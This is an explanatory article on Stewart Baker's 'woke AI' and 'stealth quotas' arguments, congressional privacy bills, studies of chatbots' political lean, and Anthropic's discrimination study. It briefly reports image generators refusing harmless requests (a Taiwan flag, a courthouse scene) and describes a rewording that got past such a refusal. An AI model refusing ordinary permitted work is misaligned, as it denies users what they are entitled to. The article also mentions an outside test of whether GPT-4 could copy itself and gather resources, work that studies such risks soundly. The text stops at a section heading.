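# Stewart Baker on "woke AI" and the 2024 Google Gemini image controversy

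## Stewart Baker and his 2022 case against correcting AI bias

Stewart Baker (1947–2026) was an American lawyer and former general counsel of the National Security Agency who argued that efforts to make artificial intelligence fair and safe give it a political slant. Civil rights groups and some of the technologists he debated answered that AI systems learn prejudice from human records and that their makers should correct it. Baker first applied his argument to software that ranks people for jobs, loans and university places. He later extended it to chatbots and image generators. Critics of these systems use the label "woke AI" for outputs they consider slanted towards progressive views on race, sex and politics.

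Baker held the NSA post from 1992 to 1994. From 2005 to 2009 he was the first policy chief of the Department of Homeland Security, with the rank of assistant secretary. According to the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers that hosted him as a speaker, he was also general counsel to the commission on the intelligence failures before the Iraq war. At the law firm Steptoe & Johnson he worked on cybersecurity, data protection and foreign investment. He knew technology law well but was not a machine-learning researcher, and on technical points he relied on experts he had consulted.

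Most of Baker's writing on AI appeared on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog that law professor Eugene Volokh created in 2002 and that the libertarian magazine Reason now hosts. Baker also ran the weekly Cyberlaw Podcast, in which he and a few guests argued over technology news, and he posted show notes for the episodes on the blog. Those notes are the main record of what was said. Because Baker wrote them, he could give his own view as much room as he liked and compress an opponent's into a sentence. They are good evidence of his positions, but they show little more about the other side than that a guest disagreed and roughly why.

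### How a model learns

A machine-learning model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on examples whose answers they already know. For each example, software measures the error in the model's output and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In Baker's example, developers train a model on millions of chest x-rays, marked to show which patients were diagnosed with lung cancer within six months. The model gradually learns to detect the tumours a specialist would find, as well as faint patterns that no specialist can see.

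Fine-tuning is further training after this first stage. Developers use a smaller set of chosen examples, or people's ratings of the model's answers, to change its behaviour as they want. A chatbot first learns to predict large amounts of text, and fine-tuning then shapes how it replies to people. Developers of a model that ranks job applicants can similarly retrain it on different data, or change the scoring so that it loses points for results they dislike. Baker based his argument on the fact that the technique works equally well whatever developers choose to reward.

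### The argument of "Stealth Quotas"

Baker published *Stealth Quotas* on The Volokh Conspiracy in October 2022. In it, he criticized the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House had released the week before, and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a privacy bill with strong bipartisan support in the House commerce committee. The blueprint was not binding. Even Hyperdimensional's *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a 2024 newsletter essay that shares many of Baker's worries, describes it as a set of guidelines, though one that showed where policy was meant to go.

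Baker's argument starts from the accuracy of AI models. Given enough data, he wrote, they are far better than people at predicting which borrowers will default or which drugs will work. Most of the experts he had consulted thought the reasons for a model's success could not be explained, which leaves people to judge it by its results alone.

Those results often differ between groups. If a human official consistently treated women or minorities worse than others, we would ask him to explain himself and condemn him if he could not. Baker thought that academics and journalists wrongly judged software the same way, calling a model racist or sexist because its output showed a disparity, without asking whether the disparity came from discrimination, history or individual choices.

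He found the same reasoning in the two documents. The blueprint defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts", and Baker granted that the word "unjustified" seems to allow exceptions. He argued that the rest of the framework ruled them out, because it called for mitigation of any disparity that could cause meaningful harm to a protected group. The ADPPA listed "disparate impact" among the harms that companies would have to mitigate. Disparate impact is a doctrine from employment law. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a neutral hiring rule can be illegal in the United States if it screens out a protected group disproportionately and the employer cannot show a business need for it. Baker used the term more broadly, for any outcome in which benefits do not reach a group in proportion to its numbers in society. Courts have usually used a narrower comparison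 group, the people qualified for the job.

If nobody can separate the legitimate factors in a model from the illegitimate ones, a developer who must remove a disparity cannot simply delete the illegitimate ones. Baker saw two remaining options. The developer can train the model on fictional data about a "fair" world, in which men and women earn the same and every neighbourhood has the same crime rate, or penalise the model whenever it gives results that are accurate but have the wrong demographics. Baker called both methods reeducation and the result a quota, even if nobody had written down a number.

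His example was an Ivy League university that wants the strongest possible class. It trains a model on ten years of applications and the grades that the admitted students went on to earn. The model becomes very good at picking applicants who will do well, and Baker expected it to pick disproportionately many Asian students. The university then retrains it to recommend fewer of them. The new class is weaker academically, but the model still finds the best applicants within each group, which would make it "the most scientific of quota systems". Baker thought the university might gladly accept a weaker class, but some applicants would be denied places because of their race.

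The last step, retraining, explains the word "stealth" because it happens at the company that builds the model, long before a university or an employer buys it. The buyer sees a product labeled "bias-free" and cannot tell how much accuracy was sacrificed for that label, and the rejected applicant learns only that the computer ranked him low. In *Congress is Preparing to Restore Quotas in College Admissions*, on The Volokh Conspiracy (May 2024), Baker gave a comic example. A company that wanted both skilled senior engineers and a winning softball team could train its promotion model to mark down engineers who cannot throw or hit. It would get the best managers consistent with winning the tournament, without anyone having to mention softball again.

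Baker's argument rests on a distinction between individual fairness, which means treating people with the same relevant record alike, and group fairness, which means equalising results between groups. He held that most Americans prefer individual fairness, that large institutions prefer group fairness because it keeps them out of court, and that no amount of retraining can deliver both.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants competing for the same 60 places, and a single test-score cutoff admits 40 from A and 20 from B.

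| Rule | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | People above the cutoff turned away | People below the cutoff admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B's admission rate at least four-fifths of A's | 33 | 27 | 7 | 7 |
| Parity | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Under parity, ten people from A who scored above the line lose their places to ten from B who scored below it. The other 50 places go to the same people as before. The middle row follows a rule of thumb from the 1978 federal employment guidelines, which treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as a sign of adverse impact. This standard is less strict than parity, an option Baker's essay doesn't discuss, but applying it still changes who gets a place because of their group.

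### Whether only a quota can close the gap

The arithmetic is correct, but it proves Baker's point only if a given score means the same thing in both groups. Suppose that most of group B's applicants went to schools without advanced courses, and that the score rewards taking such courses. Ten applicants from B might then fall below the cutoff even though they would have earned better grades than the last ten people admitted from A. Using the same cutoff for both groups would wrong those ten individuals, because their scores understate how well they would do.

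Which of the two cases holds depends on the data. Baker's university model learns from the grades of students the university admitted and has no data on how rejected applicants would have done. *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments* gives the plainer example of a bank that trains a model on its past loan decisions. If the bank discriminated in some of those years, the model learns to copy the discrimination and scores well on "accuracy" for doing so. A model that predicts repayment is less prone to this problem than one that predicts approval. Most of Baker's examples from 2022 (a cancer diagnosis, a loan default, a grade average) are also less prone to it, which makes his case look stronger than it would across the whole range of software he was writing about.

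A disparity can be corrected in more than "one way." Baker gave a counterexample himself in *Stealth quotas take a big step back in Congress*, on The Volokh Conspiracy (2024). He wrote that face recognition had worked poorly on darker skin ten or fifteen years earlier, and that better cameras, lighting, software and training data had since largely solved the problem. Those improvements raised accuracy and narrowed the gap at the same time. *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill* (MacCleery, 2024) describes a hiring model that preferred applicants named Jared who had played high school lacrosse. A developer who stops a model from rewarding lacrosse may well narrow a gap between groups without setting a target for any of them. A tester can find such a fault without fully explaining the model, by changing one line of an application and checking whether the score changes.

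Researchers would have to test individual models to find out how often a less discriminatory rule is as accurate, or nearly as accurate, as the original. Baker wrote that corrected output would be less accurate, "perhaps much less accurate", but gave no figures. The trade-off he describes is real for any disparity that remains once the data and the rule are as good as anyone can make them, but he did not show that most of the disparities people complain about are of that kind.

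Within days, one of Baker's guests raised a version of this objection. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, had already debated AI bias with Baker on a Federalist Society panel. In the notes to episode 425 of the podcast, *Curing Bias or Causing It?*, on The Volokh Conspiracy (October 2022), Baker summarizes Weaver's view in one sentence, saying that AI is a source of "secondhand racism and sexism" and that the problem will persist until people force algorithms to explain how they reach their results. "Secondhand" presumably means that the model inherits the prejudice of the people whose decisions it learned from. The notes include no examples from Weaver. Both men agreed that the lack of explanations was a serious problem, but Weaver saw it as a reason to distrust the original model, while Baker saw it as a reason to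 distrust the correction, since a quota would be as hard to detect in the model as a prejudice.

### The argument reaches Congress

The ADPPA failed because of its effect on state law, not because of quotas. The House commerce committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on 20 July 2022, as Kerry (2026) recounts in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, never brought it to the floor because California's leaders did not want a federal law to override their own. In April 2024 the chairs of the Senate and House commerce committees, the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Cathy McMorris Rodgers, released a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), which kept a very similar civil rights provision.

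Baker criticised the bill within the month. In *ALERT* (2024), an article for the conservative legal site Legal Insurrection, he warned that it would make Harvard's race-conscious admissions legal again, less than a year after the Supreme Court had struck them down. In his May post on the Volokh Conspiracy, he went through the bill's text. Section 13 required any organisation that "knowingly develops" an algorithm to evaluate it so as to reduce the risk of harm, and harm included disparate impact. The bill's definition of "covered algorithm" was broad enough to include a spreadsheet. Employment law lets an employer defend a rule by showing business necessity, such as requiring lifeguards to be able to swim, but Baker found no such defence in the bill. He also quoted the law professor Gail Heriot, who had not had to pay the $10,000 she had offered to the favourite charity of anyone who could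 name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group.

The missing defence is his best legal point, and supporters of these bills had advertised the standard he objected to. In 2022 the digital rights group Access Now wrote in *US bipartisan data privacy bill* that the ADPPA would "prohibit disparate impact in AI algorithms". Other parts of his reading go further than the text. He wrote that "no one escapes" apart from financial institutions, but the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) lists an exemption for small businesses and places the duty to conduct algorithm impact assessments on large data holders, with revenue above $250 million a year. The words he quoted called for developers to reduce a risk, which is less than requiring proportional results. He also argued that an exception for efforts to "diversify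 an applicant, participant, or customer pool" would shield Harvard from lawsuits. That exception qualified the bill's own ban on discrimination, and Baker did not show that it would have displaced the older civil rights law under which Harvard had lost. Some privacy advocates had the opposite complaint, as in The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights*.

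A second draft of the bill appeared in May, just before a subcommittee took it up on the 23rd. By Baker's account, the draft dropped the disparate impact language but still told companies to assess and mitigate harm to any "group of individuals". He attributed the change to publicity about quotas, though he noted that the drafters had not explained it. He also proposed an amendment that would have barred anyone from training, prompting or rewarding an algorithm by race, sex or similar traits in order to affect its outcomes. It made an exception only for remedying proven discrimination that had directly affected the data, and only if the people disadvantaged by the remedy could be identified and told. Read literally, the amendment might have barred the remedy he praised in face recognition, since adding darker-skinned faces to a training set may well be using race to change the results.

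The third draft, of 20 June 2024, removed the section on civil rights and algorithms, along with a right to opt out of automated decisions. The deleted sections on civil rights and algorithmic bias had filled 13 of the previous draft's 174 pages, according to The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed*. Baker declared "a complete victory" in *Stealth Quotas Bite the Dust*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. He wrote that he had no doubt committee members and staff had been reading his posts and changing the bill in response, though he had never found out which ones.

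The sequence of posts and drafts fits that claim, but nobody on the committee has publicly confirmed it, and people who followed the bill closely gave other accounts. The day after the draft came out, the IAPP, the trade association for privacy professionals, wrote in *One step forward for the American Privacy Rights Act* that it was too early to be certain of the reason. It pointed to a Politico report, published at almost the same time, of serious opposition among House Republican leaders. Joe Jones, the association's research director, told The Record that "horse trading" was the likely cause. Two years later, Kerry wrote that McMorris Rodgers dropped the provision because some Republicans opposed it. Baker may well have helped stir up that opposition, but the evidence doesn't show how much of it was his doing.

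Civil rights groups reacted at once, and more than fifty organisations asked the committee to postpone its vote and restore the protections. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition that helped lead the campaign, argued that privacy and civil rights cannot be separated. IAPP's *Stakeholders consider impacts of latest APRA draft text* quotes it as saying "it is little relief" to people denied an opportunity to hear that the denial happened privately. MacCleery, writing for the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, made the argument most likely to persuade Baker's readers. She wrote that existing discrimination law is poorly enforced and does not cover many areas in which software now makes decisions, and that untested models can disfavour anyone. She cited a Bloomberg investigation in which a hiring system built on ChatGPT marked down white men for some jobs and men of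 every group for human resources jobs. On her account, testing for disparities protects the people Baker feared for. That answers the complaint that such tests serve only favoured groups, but it does not settle what a company should do when a test finds a gap that better data will not close.

Removing the provision did not save the bill. The committee had scheduled its vote for 27 June but cancelled it minutes before the start. TechTarget's *Data privacy legislation delayed as backlash grows* attributed the cancellation to criticism from civil liberties groups. Reporters closer to the committee blamed the Republican leadership. IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise met the committee's Republicans the night before, without McMorris Rodgers. Many of those members also disliked a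 clause that would have let individuals sue companies. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

House members have since put the two halves of the old compromise into separate bills. In December 2025 they proposed an Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) summarises as a ban on discrimination and disparate impacts in algorithms, with testing before release and every year after. House Republicans proposed a new privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026, and a House panel held a hearing on it on 3 June. The bill bans uses of data that violate existing federal civil rights law but, Kerry notes, bars the Federal Trade Commission from enforcing that ban. It omits the broader provision that Baker had fought.

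## 2023: the claim that chatbots are trained to lean left

Baker's 2022 essay was about software that ranks people. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few weeks later. In December, he complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *ChatGPT Successfully Imitates a Talented Sociopath with Too Many Lawyers* about the chatbot's "legal and PC limits", but was glad that rewording a question could get around them.

Baker made the larger charge, that chatbots are trained to lean left, on 28 March 2023 in his notes to episode 450 of The Cyberlaw Podcast. He wrote that the press had a "wacky and unjustified fascination" with catching AI in "wrong think". He believed this was just a way to justify imposing left-wing values on AI output. That output already scored left or libertarian on 14 of 15 standard tests of ideology. Jim Dempsey, a lawyer and former member of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board,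 debated the point with him, but the notes don't include Dempsey's arguments. Neither does *China in the Bull Shop*, the version on Baker's blog, The Volokh Conspiracy.

Baker didn't explain how newspaper stories would change a model, but an item from two weeks earlier suggests one way. His guest Jane Bambauer had discussed a report that fear of bad press kept Google from releasing its AI. A company with that fear has a reason to train its model not to give embarrassing answers, and if reporters object mostly to right-wing answers, the training will push the model left.

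The charge combines three claims that need different evidence: that chatbots' answers lean left, that fine-tuning makes them do so, and that the companies want this.

### The source of "14 of 15"

The number matches a study of ChatGPT by David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, published in the journal *Social Sciences* that same month. Rozado (2023) gave the chatbot 15 political quizzes, often asking it to choose one of the listed answers. It scored left of centre on 14 and in the middle on the other, the Nolan Test. When he asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it often said it was neutral.

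Baker got the count right, but he wrote "AI" when Rozado had tested only ChatGPT. The 15 quizzes also aren't independent measurements, because their content overlaps considerably. Six came from one website, IDRlabs, including the English and Spanish versions of the same quiz. The January version of ChatGPT refused some questions on the fifteenth quiz, from the Pew Research Center, so Rozado used answers that an earlier version had given in December.

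ChatGPT was also changing from month to month. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is politically left-wing*, Rozado thought in December 2022 that OpenAI was moving ChatGPT towards neutrality, but changed his mind after running the larger set of quizzes in January. In mid-April 2023, a few weeks after Baker's remark, researchers at the Brookings Institution asked ChatGPT and the newer GPT-4 about political issues, starting a new chat each time. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports that some combinations of issue and wording produced consistent answers, which were often left-leaning.

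### Whether the models lean left

People rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined how much that matters for the Political Compass Test, a quiz used in many earlier studies. The test lists 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and allows four answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, with no neutral option. The answers place a respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from authoritarian to libertarian. "Libertarian" here means permissive about personal conduct, so a libertarian respondent can also favour high taxes.

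Without an instruction to pick an option, three of the four OpenAI models in the study never picked one, and the fourth did so once in 62 tries. Most of the non-answers that the researchers sampled from all ten models gave arguments for both sides. The researchers had to insist on a choice to get usable answers, in one version by adding that the user would otherwise lose their job. Small changes in wording also changed the results substantially. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" each proposition, and −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion, a bigger shift than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart.

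They also asked for free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, and told the model to take a clear stance. In these texts, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the quiz. Two thirds of the changes that affected its economic score were towards the right.

Still, GPT-3.5 and a model from the French company Mistral, the two put through the rewording test, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. Rozado stressed this consistency in a larger study, *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), which gave 11 quizzes to 24 chatbots, ten times each, with randomly varied wording around the questions. Scores typically varied by about 8% between attempts, and nearly every quiz put most of the models on the left. On the Political Compass, whose scales run from −10 to 10, they averaged −3.7 for economics and −4.2 for social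 questions. The Nolan Test again classified most of them as centrist, and Rozado could not explain why.

Rozado argued that results which consistently lean the same way are not random, and I find no result in either study that reverses the direction for chatbots as a group.

 

The size of the lean depends heavily on how the question is asked, and the quizzes probably overstate how far left a chatbot's ordinary prose is on economics.

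Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked people to judge the models instead of using the quizzes. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the replies, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) counts 180,126 such judgments, made by comparing replies head to head. On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Asked whether to keep the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition "promotes fairness" and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence.

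Respondents saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and the average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall concedes that perceptions are an imperfect measure, since a true statement can strike people as partisan. But Democrats also saw a lean towards their own side, so Republican sensitivity can't fully explain the results.

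Newer measurements complicate the evidence that chatbots lean left, but do not reverse it. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed models, which only their developers can inspect and modify, scored markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models whose weights anyone can download. They also had models label news articles by political slant, and the models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. A left-wing reader would be more likely to see a neutral article as right of centre. Sakhawat and colleagues conclude that a single left–right score is too crude. The leading companies have released new models since the paper was published in January 2026.

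Baker was therefore right about the direction in 2023, and on much thinner evidence than exists now.

### What fine-tuning contributes

The natural test is to compare a chatbot with its base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been fine-tuned. Rozado gave his quizzes to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the political centre, which seems to show that the lean appears later.

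But a model answering at random would also score near the centre. About 42% of the base models' responses were unusable. Rozado used software to sort the rest into the quizzes' allowed answers, and when he checked a sample by hand, he agreed with the software only 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the chatbots. He called the result suggestive but inconclusive. Base models might already have the lean but not show it until fine-tuning, even if politically neutral, teaches them to answer questions coherently. His later study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), again found base models near the centre on quizzes, but three other methods showed a very mild lean to the left.

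It is much clearer that fine-tuning *can* shift a model's political leaning. Rozado trained a version of GPT-3.5 further on about 32,000 passages from conservative magazines such as *National Review*, writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, and right-leaning answers he generated with another copy of GPT-3.5. The resulting model, RightWingGPT, scored on the right in the quizzes. LeftWingGPT, which he made the same way from *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker* and similar material, scored on the left. Neither needed much data or computing power. These results support the technical premise of Baker's 2022 essay, that training works equally well whatever the developer rewards, but they cannot show what OpenAI or Google did.

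OpenAI and Google presumably train their models on much of the same public text, so the fourfold difference in perceived slant probably comes in large part from choices the companies made later. The difference between closed and downloadable models is weaker indirect evidence that such choices matter, because those two groups also differ in size, age and country of origin.

A developer or user can also shift a model's default lean with a single instruction, whatever caused the lean. When Westwood and his co-authors told models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant and rated the answers more highly. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans.

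### Whether anyone intends it

Rozado warned against treating his results as evidence that companies deliberately give their models political views, and a political lean can arise in several other ways.

One possible source of the lean is the training text, much of which comes from newspapers, universities and social media platforms. In his 2023 study, Rozado pointed to surveys showing that most people who work in such institutions lean left. Another possible source is the people who rate a model's answers during fine-tuning. They may not be typical of the population, or the company's written instructions may tilt their ratings. Rozado also suggested that a model might generalise from non-political norms. For example, training a model to avoid giving offence might affect its answers on immigration. And since ChatGPT came first, other developers may have trained their models on its output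 and reproduced its lean, though he doubted that this could account for all 24 chatbots.

Rewarding truthfulness could have a similar effect if the facts on a disputed question favour the left's position. A chatbot is not being partisan when it says vaccines do not cause autism, and Rozado gave this as an example of a stance a model should take. He objected to chatbots taking sides on questions such as abortion or the death penalty, which evidence alone cannot settle. Many questions in his quizzes and in the Stanford and Dartmouth study are of this kind, so accuracy can explain only part of the lean.

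The best evidence against a deliberate plan is that many different companies produced models with the same lean. Republicans and Democrats both rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI the second most left-leaning, although the company advertises its commitment to unbiased output. Alibaba has no obvious reason to promote American progressivism. If a company that tried to avoid the lean still produced it, the lean can arise without anyone intending it.

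A company can tolerate a lean it did not plan, however. By 2025 the companies had seen two years of published tests, and a one-sentence instruction would have reduced the slant. Some may have decided that such an instruction would do more harm than the slant. Hall himself cautions that deliberate neutrality can favour the status quo, and that some facts and principles should matter more than looking balanced. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* he argues that there is still no good way to measure ideological bias, that the Trump administration demanded AI free of it without supplying a measure, and that executives are in effect left to choose their models' direction. This supports a weaker version of Baker's claim, in which companies are responsible for the lean whether or not they meant to create it.

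### Anthropic's study of discrimination

In December 2023 Baker found what looked like better evidence in a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had tested whether its model discriminated when making decisions about people. In the notes to episode 485 of The Cyberlaw Podcast, *Do AI Trust and Safety Measures Deserve to Fail?* (2023), Baker wrote that the bias was real but that telling the model to "really, really, really" avoid it had reduced it dramatically. He added that the original bias "disfavored older white men", as did the remaining bias, and that this was "buried in the paper".

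In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Anthropic's researchers used a language model to help write descriptions of 70 decisions that someone might hand to a chatbot, such as whether to make a job offer, pay an insurance claim or grant a work visa. They wrote a version of each for every combination of nine ages, five racial groups and three genders, which came to 135 versions per decision and 9,450 prompts in all. Everything else stayed the same, so a change in the answer had to come from the person's age, race or gender. They gave the prompts to Claude 2.0 and compared how likely it was to answer yes.

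The study measures the gaps in log-odds, a scale on which a score of 0.5 would raise an even chance of a yes to about 62%. Claude favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and it disfavoured people over 60. Baker was right about the direction of the bias, but some of the press reversed it. Being Black had a large effect in the applicant's favour, yet Birchtree's *LLMs can be quick to discriminate* quotes a TechCrunch report that it resulted in "the strongest discrimination", and takes this as proof that prejudice against minorities is built into the models.

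Other parts of Baker's summary need correcting. The researchers estimated the effects of age, race and gender separately and did not test combinations, so "older white men" combines three results and is not a finding about that group. The paper also did not bury the direction of the bias, which it states in its introduction. Baker's complaint would better fit Anthropic's policy memo of the same title (2023), which tells policymakers that the company found and reduced discrimination but never mentions which groups the model favoured.

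The memo also shows that two instructions nearly eliminated the bias. One told the model that discrimination is illegal, and the other told it to answer as if it had not seen the person's demographic details. Baker's joke that Anthropic's bottom line was not to use its technology "for anything that matters" was more accurate, because the company did not allow customers to use its models for high-risk automated decisions.

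The paper suggests, among other possible causes, that training meant to counter racism and sexism produced a general preference for the groups it was meant to protect. That would make the preference an accident of fine-tuning. Fox News' *Anthropic's moral compass architect suggested AI overcorrection could address historical injustices* attributes to an Anthropic employee the idea that such a preference might sometimes be justified, but this does not show that anyone trained it into Claude on purpose.

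Even if accidental, this is the closest example in the evidence to the hidden preference by race and sex that Baker feared in 2022. But telling Claude to ignore race and sex moved it towards the individual fairness he wanted, which counts against his view that correcting a model means imposing a quota. This was easy in the test because the applicants differed only in race and sex. Real applicants' records also differ, and an instruction to ignore race doesn't address gaps that come from those differences.

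A model that favours people described as Black on a form may still be prejudiced against Black people in other contexts. Werd I/O's *Covert racism in LLMs* quotes research on how models respond when dialect is the only sign of a person's race. The models were more likely to penalise a job applicant and to assign the death penalty when given text in African American English than when given text in standard American English.

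## 2023 to 2024: what Baker said "AI safety" had come to mean

People use "AI safety" for very different kinds of work. It can mean preventing catastrophes, including existential ones, in which AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. It can also mean stopping a chatbot from insulting people, repeating stereotypes or helping with crimes, which resembles the job of trust and safety teams, who decide what content an internet company allows. Between April 2023 and April 2024, Baker attacked the kind of safety work that controls speech and bias, but defended the fear of catastrophe against guests who thought it silly.

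### Baker's remarks in order

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people later signed the letter. Baker responded on 4 April in the notes to episode 451 of The Cyberlaw Podcast. He acknowledged that there "may be a safety reason" to worry about the speed of progress but found the letter "hardly persuasive", especially when safety seemed "to mostly be about stamping out bad pronouns".

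A week later his guest Jeffery Atik went through recent safety reports from OpenAI and Stanford. In *What makes AI safe?*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Baker wrote that what AI safety covers "remains opaque". He also found the term toxic because of the "ideological purges" he said Silicon Valley's content moderators had carried out in the name of trust and safety. He added that there was "no doubt" a potential existential issue lay beneath the most ambitious AI projects.

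In May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google and warned that the technology might threaten humanity. Mark MacCarthy, a technology policy scholar and regular guest, called such risks a fantasy. Baker disagreed in a Volokh Conspiracy post, *How worried should we be about "existential" AI risk?*, calling the risks "a real concern". But he said he was "deeply skeptical about other efforts to regulate AI, especially for bias", which he again described as quotas in disguise. MacCarthy and Jim Dempsey objected to that description. Baker called their pushback lively but did not record their reasons.

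Baker and MacCarthy resumed their argument on 6 June, this time without discussing bias. According to Baker's notes in Lawfare's *Debating AI Regulation*, MacCarthy thought existential risk was a science-fiction distraction from copyright, privacy, fraud and competition. Baker doubted that any of these needed a new law for AI. Copyright owners were already suing, the Federal Trade Commission could already pursue fraud and monopoly, and he considered the privacy harms speculative. He was "utterly flummoxed by the determination on the left" to treat existential threats as not worth discussing until other rules were in place. Another guest, Paul Rosenzweig, said officials in the Biden administration were having the same debate in private.

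Baker's concern about catastrophe was sincere, but it wavered. A week after that exchange he discussed an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen against regulating AI. He found it fairly persuasive until Andreessen proposed using more AI to stop people from misusing it. Baker replied that nobody stops the crimes that encryption makes possible by "throwing more crypto at the culprits". In October, though, he and the law professor Scott Shapiro wondered how dangerous AI could be when the most advanced systems got multiplication right only 85% of the time.

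By 2 April 2024 Baker was again firm that catastrophic AI risks should be taken seriously. In *Taking AI Existential Risk Seriously*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he wrote that a surprising number of people saw no reason to worry about them. He thought some of these people wanted a clever take, but that "a lot of it is ideological", driven by fear that talk of the end of the world would distract from face recognition. He recommended the Gladstone Report, a study written for the State Department's export control agency, and found its account of the danger more persuasive than its proposals for regulation. Throughout the year he was much clearer about the danger than about how to prevent it.

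### What people counted as safety in 2023

The pause letter is a poor example of Baker's complaint about pronouns, because it does not mention pronouns, diversity or discrimination. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked whether people should automate fulfilling jobs, build minds that might replace us, risk losing control of civilisation, and let machines flood the media with propaganda. It called on laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts checking compliance. It also asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, and legal liability for harm.

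Baker's remark seems to make most sense as a narrower worry about who would carry out a "safety review" and what they would look for. He did not write that the signatories wanted speech rules. They left the content of the protocols to laboratories and independent experts. If those experts came from trust and safety teams, they might well have written rules about speech.

OpenAI's recent choice of reviewers gave Baker's suspicion some basis. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the model in March 2023, describes how the company engaged more than 50 outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour. Some specialised in fairness, misinformation or "industry trust and safety", and others in chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk or cybersecurity. OpenAI conceded that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of people had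 probably affected how they probed the model's politics and values.

His word "mostly" did not. OpenAI named twelve risk areas, which can be roughly sorted by how close they are to each of Baker's two meanings:

| Speech and fairness | Crime, weapons and loss of control | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Conventional and unconventional weapons | Hallucinations (confident false statements) |
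| Stereotyping and unequal treatment of groups | Cybersecurity | Privacy |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Risky emergent behaviours | Economic impacts |
| | Interactions with other systems | Overreliance on the model |
| | Acceleration of AI development | |

Even the speech column is broader than Baker's phrase, because "harmful content" included instructions for attacks and encouragement of self-harm as well as hate speech. For emergent behaviours, OpenAI had the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet.

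OpenAI's testers did look for bias, and they found that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes. OpenAI also reported that some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote. But the company tested for such insults and stereotypes, not for unequal decisions about jobs or loans. The quotas Baker had warned of in 2022 would come from correcting those decisions, so this part of the safety work did not raise the problem he cared about most.

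A list of risk areas does not show how much staff time each one received or what users noticed. More people run into a refusal they find absurd than ask a chatbot for a nerve agent. Baker illustrated his podcast with Microsoft's image generator, and in April 2023 he complained that it treated a request for Taiwan's flag as a breach of its terms. Microsoft soon fixed that. In December the program would not draw rubble bouncing around a courthouse until he said a gas explosion had caused it, and he wrote, "Way to discredit trust and safety, Bing!" These refusals help explain his contempt for the term "AI safety", though neither concerned race, sex or pronouns.

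His other adjective, "opaque", is better supported. On 5 April 2023, the day after his remark about pronouns, OpenAI set out its policy for the general public in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023). Its main topics were protecting children, respecting privacy and improving factual accuracy, along with a ban on hateful, harassing, violent and adult material. It does not discuss bias, weapons or extinction. A reader who compared it with the GPT-4 report could reasonably have wondered what OpenAI meant by "safety".

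Over the rest of 2023, OpenAI talked more about catastrophe. In a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, it described a new team for controlling AI much smarter than people and said it planned to give the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by June. In December, *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023) described the company's approach to safety to a Senate forum "with a specific focus on catastrophic risk". Plans and testimony are weaker evidence than spending, but these count against the idea that safety had come to mean policing language.

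### Whether discrimination belongs under safety

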